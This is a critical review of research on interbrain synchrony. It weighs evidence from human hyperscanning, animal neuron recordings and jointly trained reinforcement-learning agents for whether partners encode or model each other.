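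This is a serious problem for using synchrony as evidence of modelling. The estimate that a partner is bold and the estimate that the partner is timid differ in content, which measures of synchrony hardly register. *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment* therefore used a different method, comparing how two brains represent the same images. It found a later alignment only in real pairs, which is better evidence of shared content than synchrony would be. But the pairs had learned a common rule for sorting the images, and two people who apply the same rule will represent the images alike without having to represent each other.

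Comparisons within a group avoid some of the difficulty with timing, because everyone hears the same discussion. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* describes an experiment in which three people held a discussion without an appointed leader. Synchrony appeared between the leader who emerged and the followers, but not between the followers themselves. Hearing the same discussion would not by itself produce this difference, because two followers listening to the same leader should have very similar brain activity. However, a leader and a follower may exchange more remarks than two followers do, so the difference could come from turn-taking.

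*How Can We Prove the Causality of Interbrain Synchronization?* (Gvirts Provolovski and Perlmutter, 2021) cites two further experiments of this kind. In one, each group of three included an actor who only pretended to take part, and synchrony was greater only between the two real participants. All three saw and heard similar things, but the actor was not attempting the task and may have been thinking about something else. In the other, pairs played Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The pairs showed no synchrony when they played separately, side by side. They showed it in two frontal regions both when they cooperated and when they obstructed each other, and in a third region only when they cooperated. Obstructing an opponent also requires some anticipation, so the synchrony in the third region fits shared goals better than prediction in general.

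De Felice and colleagues describe a study in which people who watched a film together, without interacting, showed more brain synchrony than shuffled pairs who had watched it separately. They suggest that sharing an experience may itself affect the brain. But the real pairs already knew each other, and their review also describes an experiment in which friends responded more similarly to films than other people did, even when each was scanned alone. If the shuffled pairs were mostly strangers, friendship alone could explain the difference. Pairs of friends who watched in separate rooms would provide a better comparison.

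Some comparisons show no effect. Zimmermann and colleagues reanalysed EEG recordings from 18 pairs who played a mirror game. The players either watched each other's hands and moved in synchrony, or moved alone without seeing each other. Synchrony between their brains did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.73), though the researchers had assumed it would. They examined only one electrode per person and one frequency band, so an effect may exist elsewhere in the recordings. Still, players can evidently coordinate their hands closely without raising the usual measure of brain synchrony at a site relevant to movement.

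*Cardiac Synchrony During Collaborative Drawing* reports another null result, for heartbeats. Real pairs did not differ substantially in synchrony from pseudo-pairs, whether they drew together or alone. The study concludes that any two people in the same situation would show comparable levels. This shows that working together need not align a bodily signal more than the situation already does, though it is not direct evidence against synchrony between brains.

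In *Together we sync*, Berni, Sacheli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging. Only a few had all four features of natural interaction that the reviewers looked for: real-time reciprocity, information flowing both ways, unpredictability, and exchanges that nobody could reproduce exactly. Simple tasks tended to produce coupling in posterior temporal regions, while complex tasks produced it in medial frontal and other regions that the review links to more demanding social reasoning. This difference might arise because complex games give players more reason to think about each other. But such games also make both players think hard at the same moments, so their frontal regions could become active together even if each player were thinking only about the rules.

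### Less synchrony with more engagement

If synchrony reflected how well people understand each other, closer and more involved partners should generally show more of it, and many studies have found that they do. De Felice and colleagues describe one in which romantic partners who did a cooperative task showed a larger increase in synchrony than friends or strangers, and the size of the increase varied with how well the couples performed.

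Other findings show the opposite. *The Influence of Shared Attention and Friendship on Emotional Processing* describes a study of romantic couples who watched emotional film clips. Couples who were more satisfied with their relationship had lower synchrony in part of the right prefrontal cortex. The paper suggests that closeness raises synchrony when people share a goal, but gives them more freedom to respond differently when a task is open-ended. This explanation is plausible, but it could fit either result unless researchers specify in advance which tasks count as open-ended.

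*Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* (2024) questions the expectation that brains synchronise during social interaction. It notes that the growing number of experiments has not made the results straightforward to interpret, and raises the possibility that subjective involvement in an interaction causes brains to desynchronise.

The formula for mutual prediction allows for this too. Suppose a brain region becomes more active when its owner acts and less active when the partner acts, so that b = −0.5 instead of 0.5. The correlation is then −0.8, but each brain carries the same amount of information about the partner as before. Synchrony could therefore be positive in one region and negative in another while both people predict each other equally well.

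Some desynchronisation may be an artefact of measurement. *A practical guide to EEG hyperscanning in joint action research* warns that the strength of the signal relative to noise can differ between conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that a rhythm over the brain's motor areas is weaker when people coordinate their movements than when they move alone or rest, which makes its phase harder to estimate. In simulations, the extra noise lowered the measured synchrony of coupled signals. The most engaged pairs could therefore appear less synchronised than they are. The evidence from real recordings was less clear, since the strength of the rhythm was related to synchrony while people rested but not while they moved.

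### The argument over causality

Besides disagreeing about what produces synchrony, researchers disagree about whether it has any effect of its own. Novembre and Iannetti (2021), in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, contrast two views. One is that synchrony is a mechanism. Areas within one brain seem to communicate better when their rhythms align, and brains take in information rhythmically, so aligned rhythms might also help information pass between people. The other is that synchrony is an epiphenomenon, a side effect of two people receiving the same input or performing the same task, which does nothing for the interaction.

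Novembre and Iannetti argue that no recording can decide between these views. They compare the problem to that of an engineer studying an electronic device, who may see that a light always comes on after a certain pattern of current but still has to change the current to find out whether it controls the light. Statistical methods that infer influence from the order of events do not solve the problem, because one event can reliably precede another without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes a storm. Novembre and Iannetti propose stimulating two brains at once, for example with weak alternating currents, to create synchrony and then measuring how the interaction changes.

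Gvirts Provolovski and Perlmutter accept that recordings show only correlation, but object to Novembre and Iannetti's proposed solution, which is to stimulate brains. In their view, synchrony depends on shared intentions, so stimulating similar regions in two people who are not engaged with each other may achieve nothing. This objection only partly applies, because Novembre and Iannetti define their method as stimulating brains during a social interaction. Only one variant of the method, which uses rhythmic sounds or other sensory stimuli, would finish before the interaction begins.

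The reply suggests neurofeedback instead. Two people would see a running measure of their synchrony as they talked or played cards, and would try to raise it. If they succeeded and then got on better, synchrony would probably be the cause. This keeps the interaction natural but gives the researcher less control. The participants might raise their synchrony by moving in time or paying closer attention to each other, and those changes could improve the interaction even if synchrony itself had no effect.

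A second reply, *Beyond correlation versus causation* (2021), agrees that stimulation is promising but rejects the claim that only stimulation can distinguish a mechanism from a side effect. It argues that the field needs explanations of how synchrony arises, and that well-designed experiments and computational models can provide them. The evidence could come from recordings of one brain or several, or from simulations.

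The second reply is more useful for the question of partner modelling. Even if stimulation proved that synchrony improves coordination, as some early experiments suggest, the aligned rhythms might only help each person notice the other's movements at the right moments, without any estimate of the other's goals. Finding that synchrony does not improve coordination would be just as inconclusive. De Felice and colleagues raise the possibility that synchrony is an epiphenomenon of mutual understanding and prediction, which Novembre and Iannetti's two options leave out. Synchrony would then have no effect of its own, but it would still be a sign that people were modelling each other.

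*How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* recommends a method that helps to explain the synchrony. An ordinary statistical model of fNIRS data predicts a person's brain activity from the task and from that person's own movements, heart rate and breathing. The cross-brain version adds the partner's behaviour, physiology and brain activity. Researchers can then estimate the formula's a and b separately instead of observing only the correlation they produce together. If b differs from zero after they account for the shared scene, the person's brain carries information about the partner's actions.

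Researchers would need to examine the moments before the partner acts to find evidence of modelling. Someone who has played several rounds with a partner should anticipate that partner's habits, while a newcomer who sees only the current round should not. If the experienced player's brain activity predicts the partner's next move and the newcomer's does not, the experienced player has probably learned something about that partner. This is difficult to test with scalp sensors, because each sensor pools the activity of many neurons and may mix those that respond to the person's own actions with those that respond to the partner's. Recordings of individual neurons in animals can separate the two groups.

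## Recordings from pairs of interacting animals

By recording from individual neurons in animals, researchers can identify the neurons that carry a shared signal, find out what each one responds to, and recalculate the correlation between the brains without those neurons. In the mutual-prediction formula, this means they can study the neurons behind a (the weight on the animal's own actions) separately from those behind b (the weight on its partner's actions).

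### Neurons for an animal's own behaviour and for its partner's

Kingsbury, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Correlated Neural Activity and Encoding of Behavior Across Brains*, recorded 7,535 neurons in 19 pairs of unfamiliar mice that moved freely in an open arena. The neurons were in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour. Each mouse wore a miniature microscope that filmed a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Average activity in the two brains rose and fell together, and the correlation was strongest with no delay between them. The main analysis used the pairs that interacted most, and pairs that interacted little showed a weaker correlation.

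The researchers then tested other explanations for the correlation. It stayed the same when they left out periods in which both mice rested, and it was no weaker when the mice tended to be active at different times. It fell significantly when a barrier separated the mice, or when the researchers paired recordings of mice from different sessions. These mismatched pairs showed no correlation even at moments when the two mice's annotated behaviour matched.

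The researchers also predicted one mouse's average brain activity from the behaviour of both mice. Adding the partner's brain activity improved the predictions, so they concluded that moment-to-moment behaviour could not fully explain the match. But they had described behaviour with 15 categories, which do not record how fast or forcefully a mouse moved. The partner's brain activity may have improved the predictions by supplying such details.

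Kingsbury and colleagues used the tube test to find out what single neurons responded to. In this test, two mice meet head-on in a narrow tube, and each can approach, push or retreat. About 21 per cent of neurons responded only to the mouse's own behaviour and 8 per cent only to its opponent's. Nearly all of the second group responded to one type of behaviour, such as the opponent's retreat. These neurons responded even when the recorded mouse was not visibly doing anything. A decoder that used the whole population of neurons could also identify which mouse was acting.

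When one mouse pushes, "own push" neurons become active in its brain and "opponent push" neurons become active in the other's, so average activity can rise in both brains although only one mouse has acted. Removing either group of neurons from the calculation weakened the correlation between the brains, while removing neurons that responded to neither mouse did not. Removing "opponent push" neurons had about 63 per cent more effect per neuron than removing "own push" neurons.

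Garcia-Font, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022), in *Ca2+ imaging of self and other in medial prefrontal cortex*, criticised how this experiment scored behaviour. They distinguished pushing from resisting a push in their own tube tests with rats, and they point out that Kingsbury and colleagues appear to have counted both as pushing. If one animal pushes while the other resists, both exert effort at once, so their average brain activity is likely to correlate strongly. Restricting the analysis to moments when the recorded mouse was motionless helps, as Garcia-Font and colleagues acknowledge, but a mouse resisting a push may look motionless while its muscles are working hard. Neurons that respond to an opponent's retreat are therefore better evidence of partner encoding than neurons that respond to its push.

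The rat study found some neurons that became active in a winning rat when it was standing still and its opponent withdrew. Another category, about 14 per cent of the recorded neurons, responded only to a combination of behaviours, such as one rat pushing while the other resisted. Garcia-Font and colleagues interpret these categories as evidence that the activity has a cognitive dimension. However, a neuron can respond to a visible withdrawal without representing the reason for it.

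The researchers compared each neuron's response with shuffled data for each of six behaviours, and counted the neuron as specific to a behaviour if its response exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled data. With six independent tests, 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, of neurons unrelated to any behaviour would pass at least one. The researchers classed 26.6 per cent of neurons as specific to one behaviour. Some of these responses are probably real, but the count alone does not show it. The neurons also kept their specific preferences in only about 20 per cent of sessions. One neuron responded to some behaviour in all five sessions, but the behaviour changed from session to session.

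### A model of coupling between bats

In 2019 Wujie Zhang and Michael Yartsev reported correlated activity in the frontal cortices of interacting Egyptian fruit bats. A Neuroscience News summary of the work, *Bats' brains sync when they socialize*, quotes the simple explanation that brains "engage each other indirectly through our behaviors". Zhang, Rose and Yartsev turned this idea into a mathematical model in a 2022 follow-up, *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*.

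The researchers recorded the same bats together in one chamber and apart in two identical chambers. In the separate chambers, the bats were alone, heard identical recordings of bat calls, or interacted with other partners. They split the activity of the two bats in each pair, a₁ and a₂, into the mean, (a₁ + a₂)/2, and half the difference, (a₁ − a₂)/2. When the bats were together, the mean varied widely and slowly, while the difference was small and fluctuated fast. When they were apart, the two components were similar in size and speed. The main analysis used the strength of fast electrical activity around the electrodes, and single neurons showed the same pattern.

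The model has one equation for each bat:

τ da₁/dt = −C_S a₁ + C_I a₂ + b₁

τ da₂/dt = −C_S a₂ + C_I a₁ + b₂

C_S pulls each bat's activity back towards its resting level, C_I lets each bat's activity raise the other's, and b is the effect of the bat's own behaviour. The constant τ sets the overall speed. Adding and subtracting the equations gives separate ones for the mean M and the half-difference D:

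τ dM/dt = −(C_S − C_I)M + b_M

τ dD/dt = −(C_S + C_I)D + b_D

If C_S is 1 and C_I is 0.5, the mean returns to rest at a rate of 0.5 and the difference at a rate of 1.5. If the inputs are also random, equally strong and unrelated between the bats, the mean has three times the variance of the difference, so the correlation between the bats is 0.5. Setting C_I to zero removes the contrast between the mean and the difference, as in the separate chambers.

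Zhang, Rose and Yartsev interpret C_I as the combined effect of movement, perception and attention. One bat moves, the second perceives the movement, and the second bat's brain activity rises if it is paying attention. This account doesn't require either bat to estimate what the other wants. If either did, the model would include the effect in C_I along with everything else that links the two brains. A good fit therefore cannot distinguish partner encoding from partner modelling.

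Common input can also produce the contrast between the mean and the difference, so the contrast does not establish coupling either. In the earlier toy case of common input, the mean has a variance of 1.5 and the half-difference a variance of 0.5, so the ratio is again 3 and the correlation is again 0.5. If the common signal changes slowly and the noise changes quickly, the mean will also change more slowly than the difference. The sessions with identical recorded calls suggest that shared sound is unlikely to be the common signal, but it could still be a state that both bats enter only when they are together, such as excitement.

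The paper's reviewers at the journal *eLife* all agreed that the first version had serious weaknesses. The model used a separate value of b for each behaviour, and the reviewers could not tell how the researchers had chosen these values. With so many adjustable values and so few results to reproduce, reproducing them would be little evidence that the model was right. The reviewers also found no direct comparison between simulated and recorded activity. They objected that the model treated behaviour only as an input, as though a bat's brain activity had no influence on what it did next.

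In response, Zhang, Rose and Yartsev replaced the behavioural inputs with random noise, which left C_S and C_I as the only parameters, and the model still reproduced both results. This answers the complaint about complexity well. They also ran the full model on the bats' observed behaviour, and its output had an average correlation of 0.72 with the recorded activity. That figure is less persuasive because they had set each behaviour's value to the average activity recorded during that behaviour. The model might fit nearly as well with C_I set to zero. They accepted the objection about behaviour and called for a model in which brain activity also controls what the bats do.

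### Shared dimensions in two types of neuron

The studies of mice and bats described so far mostly compared one signal per brain. Zhang, Phi and colleagues applied PLSC to populations of neurons in the same region Kingsbury and colleagues studied, and compared two types of neuron. Glutamatergic neurons, the majority in the cortex, usually excite other neurons, while GABAergic neurons usually inhibit them. In the main experiments, the researchers recorded 9,006 glutamatergic neurons in 13 pairs of male mice and 3,331 GABAergic neurons in 14 pairs. They also recorded from 17 pairs of females, and some of these females were in more than one pair.

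Each session began with two mice that were strangers, separated by a solid opaque board for 10 minutes. The researchers then removed the board and let the mice interact for 20 minutes. Both types of neuron had several shared dimensions during the interaction and no significant ones during the separation. The shorter recording is unlikely to explain the lack of shared dimensions during the separation, since a minute can be enough for them to appear. But the separation always came first, so its effect is hard to distinguish from that of time spent in the cage. The researchers also compared the average activity of mice from different sessions and found no correlation significantly above chance.

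About 30 per cent of the variance in GABAergic neurons' activity lay in the shared subspace, compared with about 5 per cent for glutamatergic neurons. The difference remained when the researchers used equal numbers of the two types. Social behaviour also drove responses in 45 per cent of GABAergic neurons, compared with 10 per cent of glutamatergic neurons. When the researchers removed the GABAergic neurons that responded most strongly to social behaviour, the correlation between the brains fell.

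The 30 per cent figure is the share of the variance in a mouse's activity that lies along the shared directions, and the partner's activity matches only part of it. If the correlation along those directions were 0.5, the partner's activity would account for a quarter of the variance there, or 7.5 per cent of the total. The figure also depends on how strongly the activity of neurons in the same brain is correlated. GABAergic activity varied along fewer dimensions than glutamatergic activity, so a single direction could capture more of it. When the researchers disrupted the correlations within each brain, the covariance of the top shared dimension fell, as it did when they disrupted the timing between brains.

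### Separating coordinated from uncoordinated behaviour

Zhang, Phi and colleagues tested in four steps whether coordinated movement alone could explain the shared subspace:

1. They tracked seven points on each mouse's body in video and measured the direction of its head. From these data they derived 75 features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between body and tail.
2. They applied CCA to these features. Combinations that passed a time-shift test formed the coordinated part of behaviour, and the rest formed the uncoordinated part.
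3. They used a form of regression to predict activity in the shared subspace from the behaviour of both mice.
4. They shifted the partner's behaviour in time, left the subject's own behaviour in place, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

The fourth step provides the evidence of partner encoding. The coordinated part of the partner's behaviour can be inferred from the subject's own, so the predictions get worse only if the activity carries information about the partner beyond what the subject's movements provide.

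Coordinated behaviour accounted for only 9 per cent of the variance in the mice's behaviour, and only 20 per cent even when one mouse was attacking or chasing while the other defended itself or fled. In most pairs, the coordinated movements differed between the two mice.

In GABAergic neurons, the behaviour of both mice explained about 28 per cent of the variance in the shared subspace, compared with about 13 per cent of the variance in activity as a whole. The partner's uncoordinated behaviour accounted for 20 per cent of the explained variance in the shared subspace, or about 5.6 per cent of that subspace's total variance. Since the shared subspace holds 30 per cent of the variance in all the recorded GABAergic activity, this is roughly 1.7 per cent of the overall variance. The signal is small, but coordinated movement does not readily explain it. In the unique subspace, the partner's contribution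 was near chance.

The partner's uncoordinated behaviour was also represented 2.3 times as strongly in the shared subspace as in total activity. This enrichment is not very surprising, because PLSC finds directions that covary with the partner's brain activity, which carries information about the partner's movements. If any neurons in the subject respond to those movements, PLSC will tend to select them. The important finding is that such neurons exist, which agrees with the tube test.

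Zhang, Phi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that the neurons encode another animal's behaviour, but delayed reactions could still produce the same result. Suppose the subject always copies an irregular movement of its partner one second later. The movements are then uncorrelated at any given moment, so CCA classes them as uncoordinated. Brain activity that prepares the subject's reaction would follow the partner's movement before the subject moved, so it would look like partner encoding. Coordination between the mice peaked at zero delay, which suggests that long delays were not typical, but the correlation did not differ significantly at delays of up to a second in either direction. Adding each mouse's later movements to the regression would test whether delayed reactions explain the result. In the tube test, some neurons responded to an opponent while the recorded mouse stayed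 still, which already makes delayed reactions less likely to explain all of the apparent partner encoding.

The evidence for partner encoding is therefore good, but the analysis cannot show partner modelling. All 75 features describe the partner's body, which the other mouse can see, hear, smell or touch. A neuron that responds whenever something large approaches would pass the test, even if the mouse had no estimate of whether its partner was about to attack or just sniff.

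To test for modelling, researchers could adapt the varied-goal control to mice. For example, they could let one mouse meet an aggressive stranger and later a timid one, then compare its brain activity at moments when the two strangers had the same posture, speed and distance. Zhang, Phi and colleagues recorded some mice with two partners and found that the shared directions in GABAergic neurons were more similar across partners than chance predicts. This result fits either explanation, because a general detector of approaching mice and an estimate of aggressiveness would both use the same direction with every partner. But the estimate of aggressiveness would have a high value with an aggressive partner and a low value with a timid one, so researchers would need to compare values along the direction at matched moments.

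### Sounds, smells and physical contact

Some forms of common input exist only while animals interact. For example, two wrestling mice feel the contact at the same instant, and both hear it when one of them calls. A barrier or pseudo-pairing removes these inputs, as it would the shout in the laboratory, so neither control can rule them out as an explanation for the shared activity. Zhang, Phi and colleagues measured movement in detail but did not record calls, smells or the force of contact.

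*A perspective on neuroethology* describes recordings from pairs of birds singing to each other. Hearing the partner was crucial for synchronising activity in the brain regions that prepare song, and the synchrony did not appear in anaesthetised birds.

Michelson, Bolaños and colleagues (2023) tested contact between mice more directly in *Meso-Py*. They fixed two mice's heads in place and slid one mouse along a rail until the animals' whiskers could touch. The average correlation between the two brains' activity rose from about zero to 0.19, compared with 0.02 for mismatched pairs. It did not rise significantly when a copper mesh or an opaque sheet kept the whiskers apart, although the mice could probably still smell each other. A microphone detected no ultrasonic calls. So in this experiment, smell alone did not produce a detectable correlation, and calls were not needed for one.

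The barriers also reduced coordination between the mice's movements, so the result does not separate the effect of touch from that of moving at the same time. The correlation extended across the surface of the cortex, with no significant differences between regions. Michelson and colleagues suggest that simultaneous bouts of movement may have driven it. Their mice were restrained under infrared light and had little opportunity for complex social behaviour. Correlated brain activity can therefore appear in a very simple encounter, but the correlations in freely moving mice may also have other sources.

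### Arousal

Alertness changes the activity of many neurons at once, so if two animals become alert together, their neural activity will correlate even if neither represents anything specific about the other.

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Social context modulates multibrain broadband dynamics and functional brain-to-brain coupling*, recorded electrical activity from the prefrontal cortex of four mice at a time. The ratio of fast to slow activity depended strongly on whether a mouse was moving around, moving only its head or inactive. Mice housed together tended to be active and inactive at the same times, partly because they huddled for long periods. The researchers estimated how much correlation between brains to expect from this similarity in behavior and subtracted it. The remaining correlation was still higher when the mice were together than when each was alone.

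This counts against the simplest version of the arousal explanation. But three movement states are a crude measure of arousal, since a motionless mouse may be asleep or watching its neighbour intently. Pupil size or heart rate would give a finer measure.

Arousal may also have contributed to the results of Zhang, Phi and colleagues. Pairs that spent more time attacking had a larger GABAergic shared subspace. The researchers attribute this to the attention that fighting demands, but fighting should also arouse both animals. Arousal could even be mistaken for partner encoding, because a sudden movement by the partner might startle the subject and change the activity of many neurons without any of them representing the movement.

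Two findings suggest that arousal is not the whole explanation. First, different shared dimensions involved largely different groups of neurons, whereas a single state of arousal would tend to produce one dominant dimension. Second, most of the neurons that responded to an opponent's behaviour in the tube test responded differently to pushes, approaches and retreats. Arousal would not readily produce such selective responses unless each behaviour aroused the mouse to a different degree.

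Kingsbury and colleagues also found that correlations between brains predicted future social interactions and which mouse would dominate, but the same caution applies. That researchers could predict these outcomes from the correlations does not show that the mice predicted them too. Two highly aroused mice may simply be more likely to engage with each other again.

### What behaviour leaves unexplained

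Tracked behaviour left about 72 per cent of the variance in the GABAergic shared subspace unexplained. This remainder need not reflect partner models, because much of it may not be shared between the mice. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed above, 75 per cent of the variance along the shared directions would be private to one mouse. Behaviour could then explain all of the matching activity and still leave 72 per cent of the variance unexplained.

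A more informative test would subtract the activity that behaviour predicts from both brains' recordings, then check whether the remaining activity still correlates. If it did, the correlation might still come from contact, calls, arousal or movements that the cameras missed, all of which researchers can measure to some extent. They could then test whether any remaining signal depended on the partner's history, for instance by letting a mouse watch a stranger win or lose a fight before meeting it. If the signal differed between strangers the mouse had seen win and strangers it had seen lose, at moments when both behaved alike, that would be the first sign that the mouse was estimating something about its partner beyond visible behaviour.

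## Reinforcement-learning agents trained together

Artificial agents avoid several problems that complicate recordings from mice. A simulated chaser's only input is the numbers that researchers pass to its network, so physical contact and calls cannot affect its activity. Researchers can also record every unit in the network. The grid world of Zhang, Phi and colleagues is therefore a good place to test whether common input and coordinated behaviour are enough to produce a shared subspace.

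### What the chasers and explorers learned

Each chaser and its explorer had separate networks that shared no weights. The researchers trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Each pair trained for 20,000 rounds of 4,000 steps, or 80 million steps in total, in episodes of 100 steps. New tiles and collisions affected the rewards of both agents, whatever their main aim.

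The researchers trained ten pairs in this social version of the task and ten in a non-social version. In the non-social version, a collision earned no more than an uneventful step, and neither agent received its partner's position.

As training went on, social chasers collided with explorers more often and kept them in view more of the time. The explorers' rewards rose steeply at first, then fell as the chasers improved. Non-social agents visited more and more tiles but collided about as often as untrained ones.

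The researchers also tested the agents against a partner that moved at random. Social chasers still collided with it more than non-social chasers did. A random partner has no goal or habits to estimate, so a chaser can evidently do well by heading for its partner's current position. The chasers' movements after training are also consistent with this explanation, as they tended to be within 60 degrees of the direction toward the explorer. Simple pursuit would produce the same pattern, because one of the four possible moves always lies within 45 degrees of that direction. A chaser that predicted the explorer's route would sometimes step to the side to cut it off.

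### Partner encoding in the networks

Zhang, Phi and colleagues applied PLSC to the trained pairs and found that social agents had significantly more shared dimensions than non-social agents, and that their top shared dimension was more strongly correlated. Shifting one agent's activity in time reduced the covariance of that dimension in social pairs but not in non-social ones. As in the mice, largely different units contributed to the top shared and unique dimensions.

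A classifier could detect collisions, as well as the partner's approaches and escapes, from a social agent's activity. It could not identify the partner's behaviour from a non-social agent's activity, as expected, because those agents had no input about their partners. Even in social agents, the classifier may have detected the distance between the two agents rather than the escapes themselves. Explorers probably flee more often when the chaser is close, so a classifier might do better than chance from distance alone.

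The researchers then measured how much of an agent's activity could be explained by its partner's behaviour but not by its own. They focused on the part of the activity that affects the agent's next move. The network's output layer turns the activity of all 256 units into four scores, one for each direction of movement, so only a few combinations of units affect the choice. Partner information in those combinations can influence behaviour, so it is better evidence than partner information found just anywhere in the network.

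Partner encoding was stronger in chasers than in explorers, and the difference remained when the researchers trained new agents with different reward values. This probably reflects how the agents use their input. A chaser needs to know where the explorer is throughout the chase, while an explorer can ignore a chaser at the edge of its view and carry on visiting tiles. Unequal access to information is unlikely to explain the difference, because if each field of vision is centred on its agent, either both agents can see each other or neither can.

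Partner encoding in social chasers also increased during training, and chasers with more of it collided more often. Zhang, Phi and colleagues suggest that chasers that represent their partner better also perform better. However, anything else that improves with training would correlate with performance in a similar way. Better performance could also increase partner encoding, because a chaser that stays close to the explorer has it in view more of the time, so the explorer's position will account for more of the chaser's activity. Comparing chasers at the same stage of training, using only steps when the explorer is in view, would remove both problems.

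### Did the control rule out common input?

The two agents in a social pair receive overlapping information by design. Each agent's input is 200 numbers. The first 100 mark the agent's own tile, with a 1 for that tile and a 0 for every other. The remaining 100 mark the partner's tile in the same way, or are all 0 if the partner is out of view. If the chaser is on tile 34, the explorer is on tile 36, and they are in view of each other, the chaser's input encodes the pair (34, 36) and the explorer's encodes (36, 34).

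The blanks are also a common input. With centred fields of vision, the partner's position disappears from both inputs at the same step and later returns to both at once. If both networks respond to the partner's position, their activity may change together at those steps, which could be enough to produce a shared dimension.

Zhang, Phi and colleagues tested whether shared input explained the shared subspace. They let non-social agents see their partners, either within the usual 7-by-7 field or across the whole arena, and repeated the PLSC analysis. These agents had almost no shared dimensions. The researchers concluded that shared activity arises mainly from social interaction, not from shared input.

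That conclusion depends on whether the non-social networks responded to the input. They had learned their task without it, so the weights connecting the partner's position to the network had always multiplied zeros. Reward has no effect on such weights, because the correction that training makes to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. But the researchers also used L2 regularization, which penalises large weights by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the quantity that training minimises. They set λ to 0.3. For a weight on an input that is always blank, the penalty is the only influence left. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate η, a weight that starts at w₀ will have shrunk after n updates to

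wₙ = w₀(1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ

If the learning rate is 0.0001, the weight halves about every 11,600 updates. PPO usually makes several updates per round of training. Ten per round would make 200,000 in total and shrink the weight to about six millionths of its original size. The output of a network with weights this small would barely depend on its partner's position, even after the researchers supplied it.

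This problem arises if the researchers showed agents their partners only after training, which they probably did. The Methods section describes providing the agents with vision and recomputing the shared subspace, but doesn't mention retraining, although the researchers do say that they retrained agents to test different reward values. They also report training ten pairs for each of two tasks, social and non-social, and list no additional group for a non-social task with vision. The wording leaves some doubt, and the Methods don't give the input weights, which would show how far the networks could respond.

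Two results also suggest that the non-social networks barely responded to their partners. First, they had no shared dimensions. Two agents at random positions on the grid would see each other about a third of the time, so if both networks had responded when the partner appeared or disappeared, we would expect at least one shared dimension over thousands of recorded steps. Second, partner encoding in non-social chasers decreased during training. A network that never receives the partner's position has no such information to lose, so the decrease makes most sense if the researchers supplied the position for this measurement and the network's weights on it had shrunk.

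Retraining might not have solved the problem. Knowing the partner's location does not help a non-social agent earn reward, so the penalty would still tend to shrink the weights on that information. Either way, the control shows that giving two agents access to the same information is not enough to produce a shared subspace. It provides little evidence about two agents that both use that information. It is evidence against some other common causes, since non-social agents moved around the same grid and presumably started new episodes on the same schedule.

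A better control would remove the interaction but keep networks that respond to both positions. A researcher could record the positions from one game, then feed them to a social chaser from a second pair and a social explorer from a third. These two agents would never have interacted, and their choices would not affect what either received next. If they had about as many shared dimensions as a real pair, responding to the same positions would be enough to explain the shared subspace. This result seems likely, because the chaser from the original game would respond to the recording exactly as it did during live play.

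The researchers also report that identical actions do not explain the shared dimensions. But agents coordinating in a chase often act differently from each other, so most coordinated behaviour could still explain the shared dimensions.

### From partner encoding to partner modelling

The experiment gives good evidence for three of the four claims about a pair of agents: common input, coordinated behaviour and partner encoding. It gives no evidence for the fourth, partner modelling, because each social chaser trained with only one explorer, whose goal never changed.

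UCLA Health quotes a much broader interpretation, that the study has identified "a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system" processes social information. The similarities between mice and agents are real, but some may result from the method, because PLSC will find shared dimensions in any two systems that respond strongly enough to the same changing quantity.

The varied-goal control could test for partner modelling in the grid world. Suppose that in each episode the explorer earns reward only for tiles in one half of the grid, either left or right, and only its own network receives information about which half. A chaser that works out which half the explorer is rewarded for can search there after losing sight of the explorer.

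As the explorer's moves reveal the goal, a decoder should get better at predicting the goal from the chaser's activity. But the chaser might only remember where it last saw the explorer. The most useful episodes for checking this would be those in which the explorer starts in the half without the goal and disappears from view while still there. A chaser that relies on memory would search near where the explorer disappeared, while one that has inferred the goal should head for the other half.

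In the same experiment, the explorer's activity would encode its goal from the beginning, so PLSC applied across many episodes might find a dimension of the shared subspace that separates left-goal from right-goal episodes in both agents. If that dimension appeared in the chaser only after the explorer had revealed its goal, it would be better evidence of modelling than any of the dimensions found so far.

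### Three further environments

Zhang, Phi and colleagues also found shared dimensions in three other tasks. In the mutual interaction task, agents had the same grid and field of vision, but both earned 1 point when they interacted cooperatively. They earned 0.1 for exploration alone and lost 0.1 for all other events. Agents therefore do not need opposing goals to have a shared subspace. But a common goal makes shared activity harder to interpret, as with the monkeys that separately planned the same reaches.

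The second task, Coins, is a spatial version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better by cooperating. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a 3-by-3 grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents ignore colour and half the coins they take are the other's, their combined score averages zero per coin. If each takes only its own colour, they gain 1 point per coin.

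In Coins, whether an agent benefits from restraint depends on how the other agent will behave, so a model of its partner could be useful. The researchers note that agents trained with ordinary PPO do not learn to cooperate and instead pick up any available coin. Their agents used a gated recurrent network, which retains information for longer than the simple network in the grid world. Longer memory would help an agent learn about its partner's habits, but it would also help with keeping track of the coins. Since both agents can respond to the same coins, a shared subspace cannot show which of these the agents use the memory for.

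The most complex task came from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments from DeepMind. A gatherer collects apples and acorns while a capturer tries to intercept it. An apple is worth 1 point immediately. An acorn is worth up to 18, but the gatherer must eat it in three bites and cannot move for five steps while eating. It can carry the acorn to a 3-by-3 zone that the capturer cannot enter. Zhang, Phi and colleagues used agents from earlier research, which receive images of their surroundings instead of coordinates and have a third type of recurrent network. These agents also had shared dimensions, so such dimensions do not depend on one network design or on inputs that list both positions.

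Stamina in Melting Pot could also be used to test partner modelling. Every action except resting uses up stamina. After an action, a gatherer freezes for one step if it has plenty of stamina and for four if it has none. A capturer that could estimate the gatherer's stamina would know when to strike. Unless the images show stamina, the capturer would have to infer it from the gatherer's recent actions. Researchers could test whether the capturer's activity differs between tired and fresh gatherers that look alike and are equally far away.

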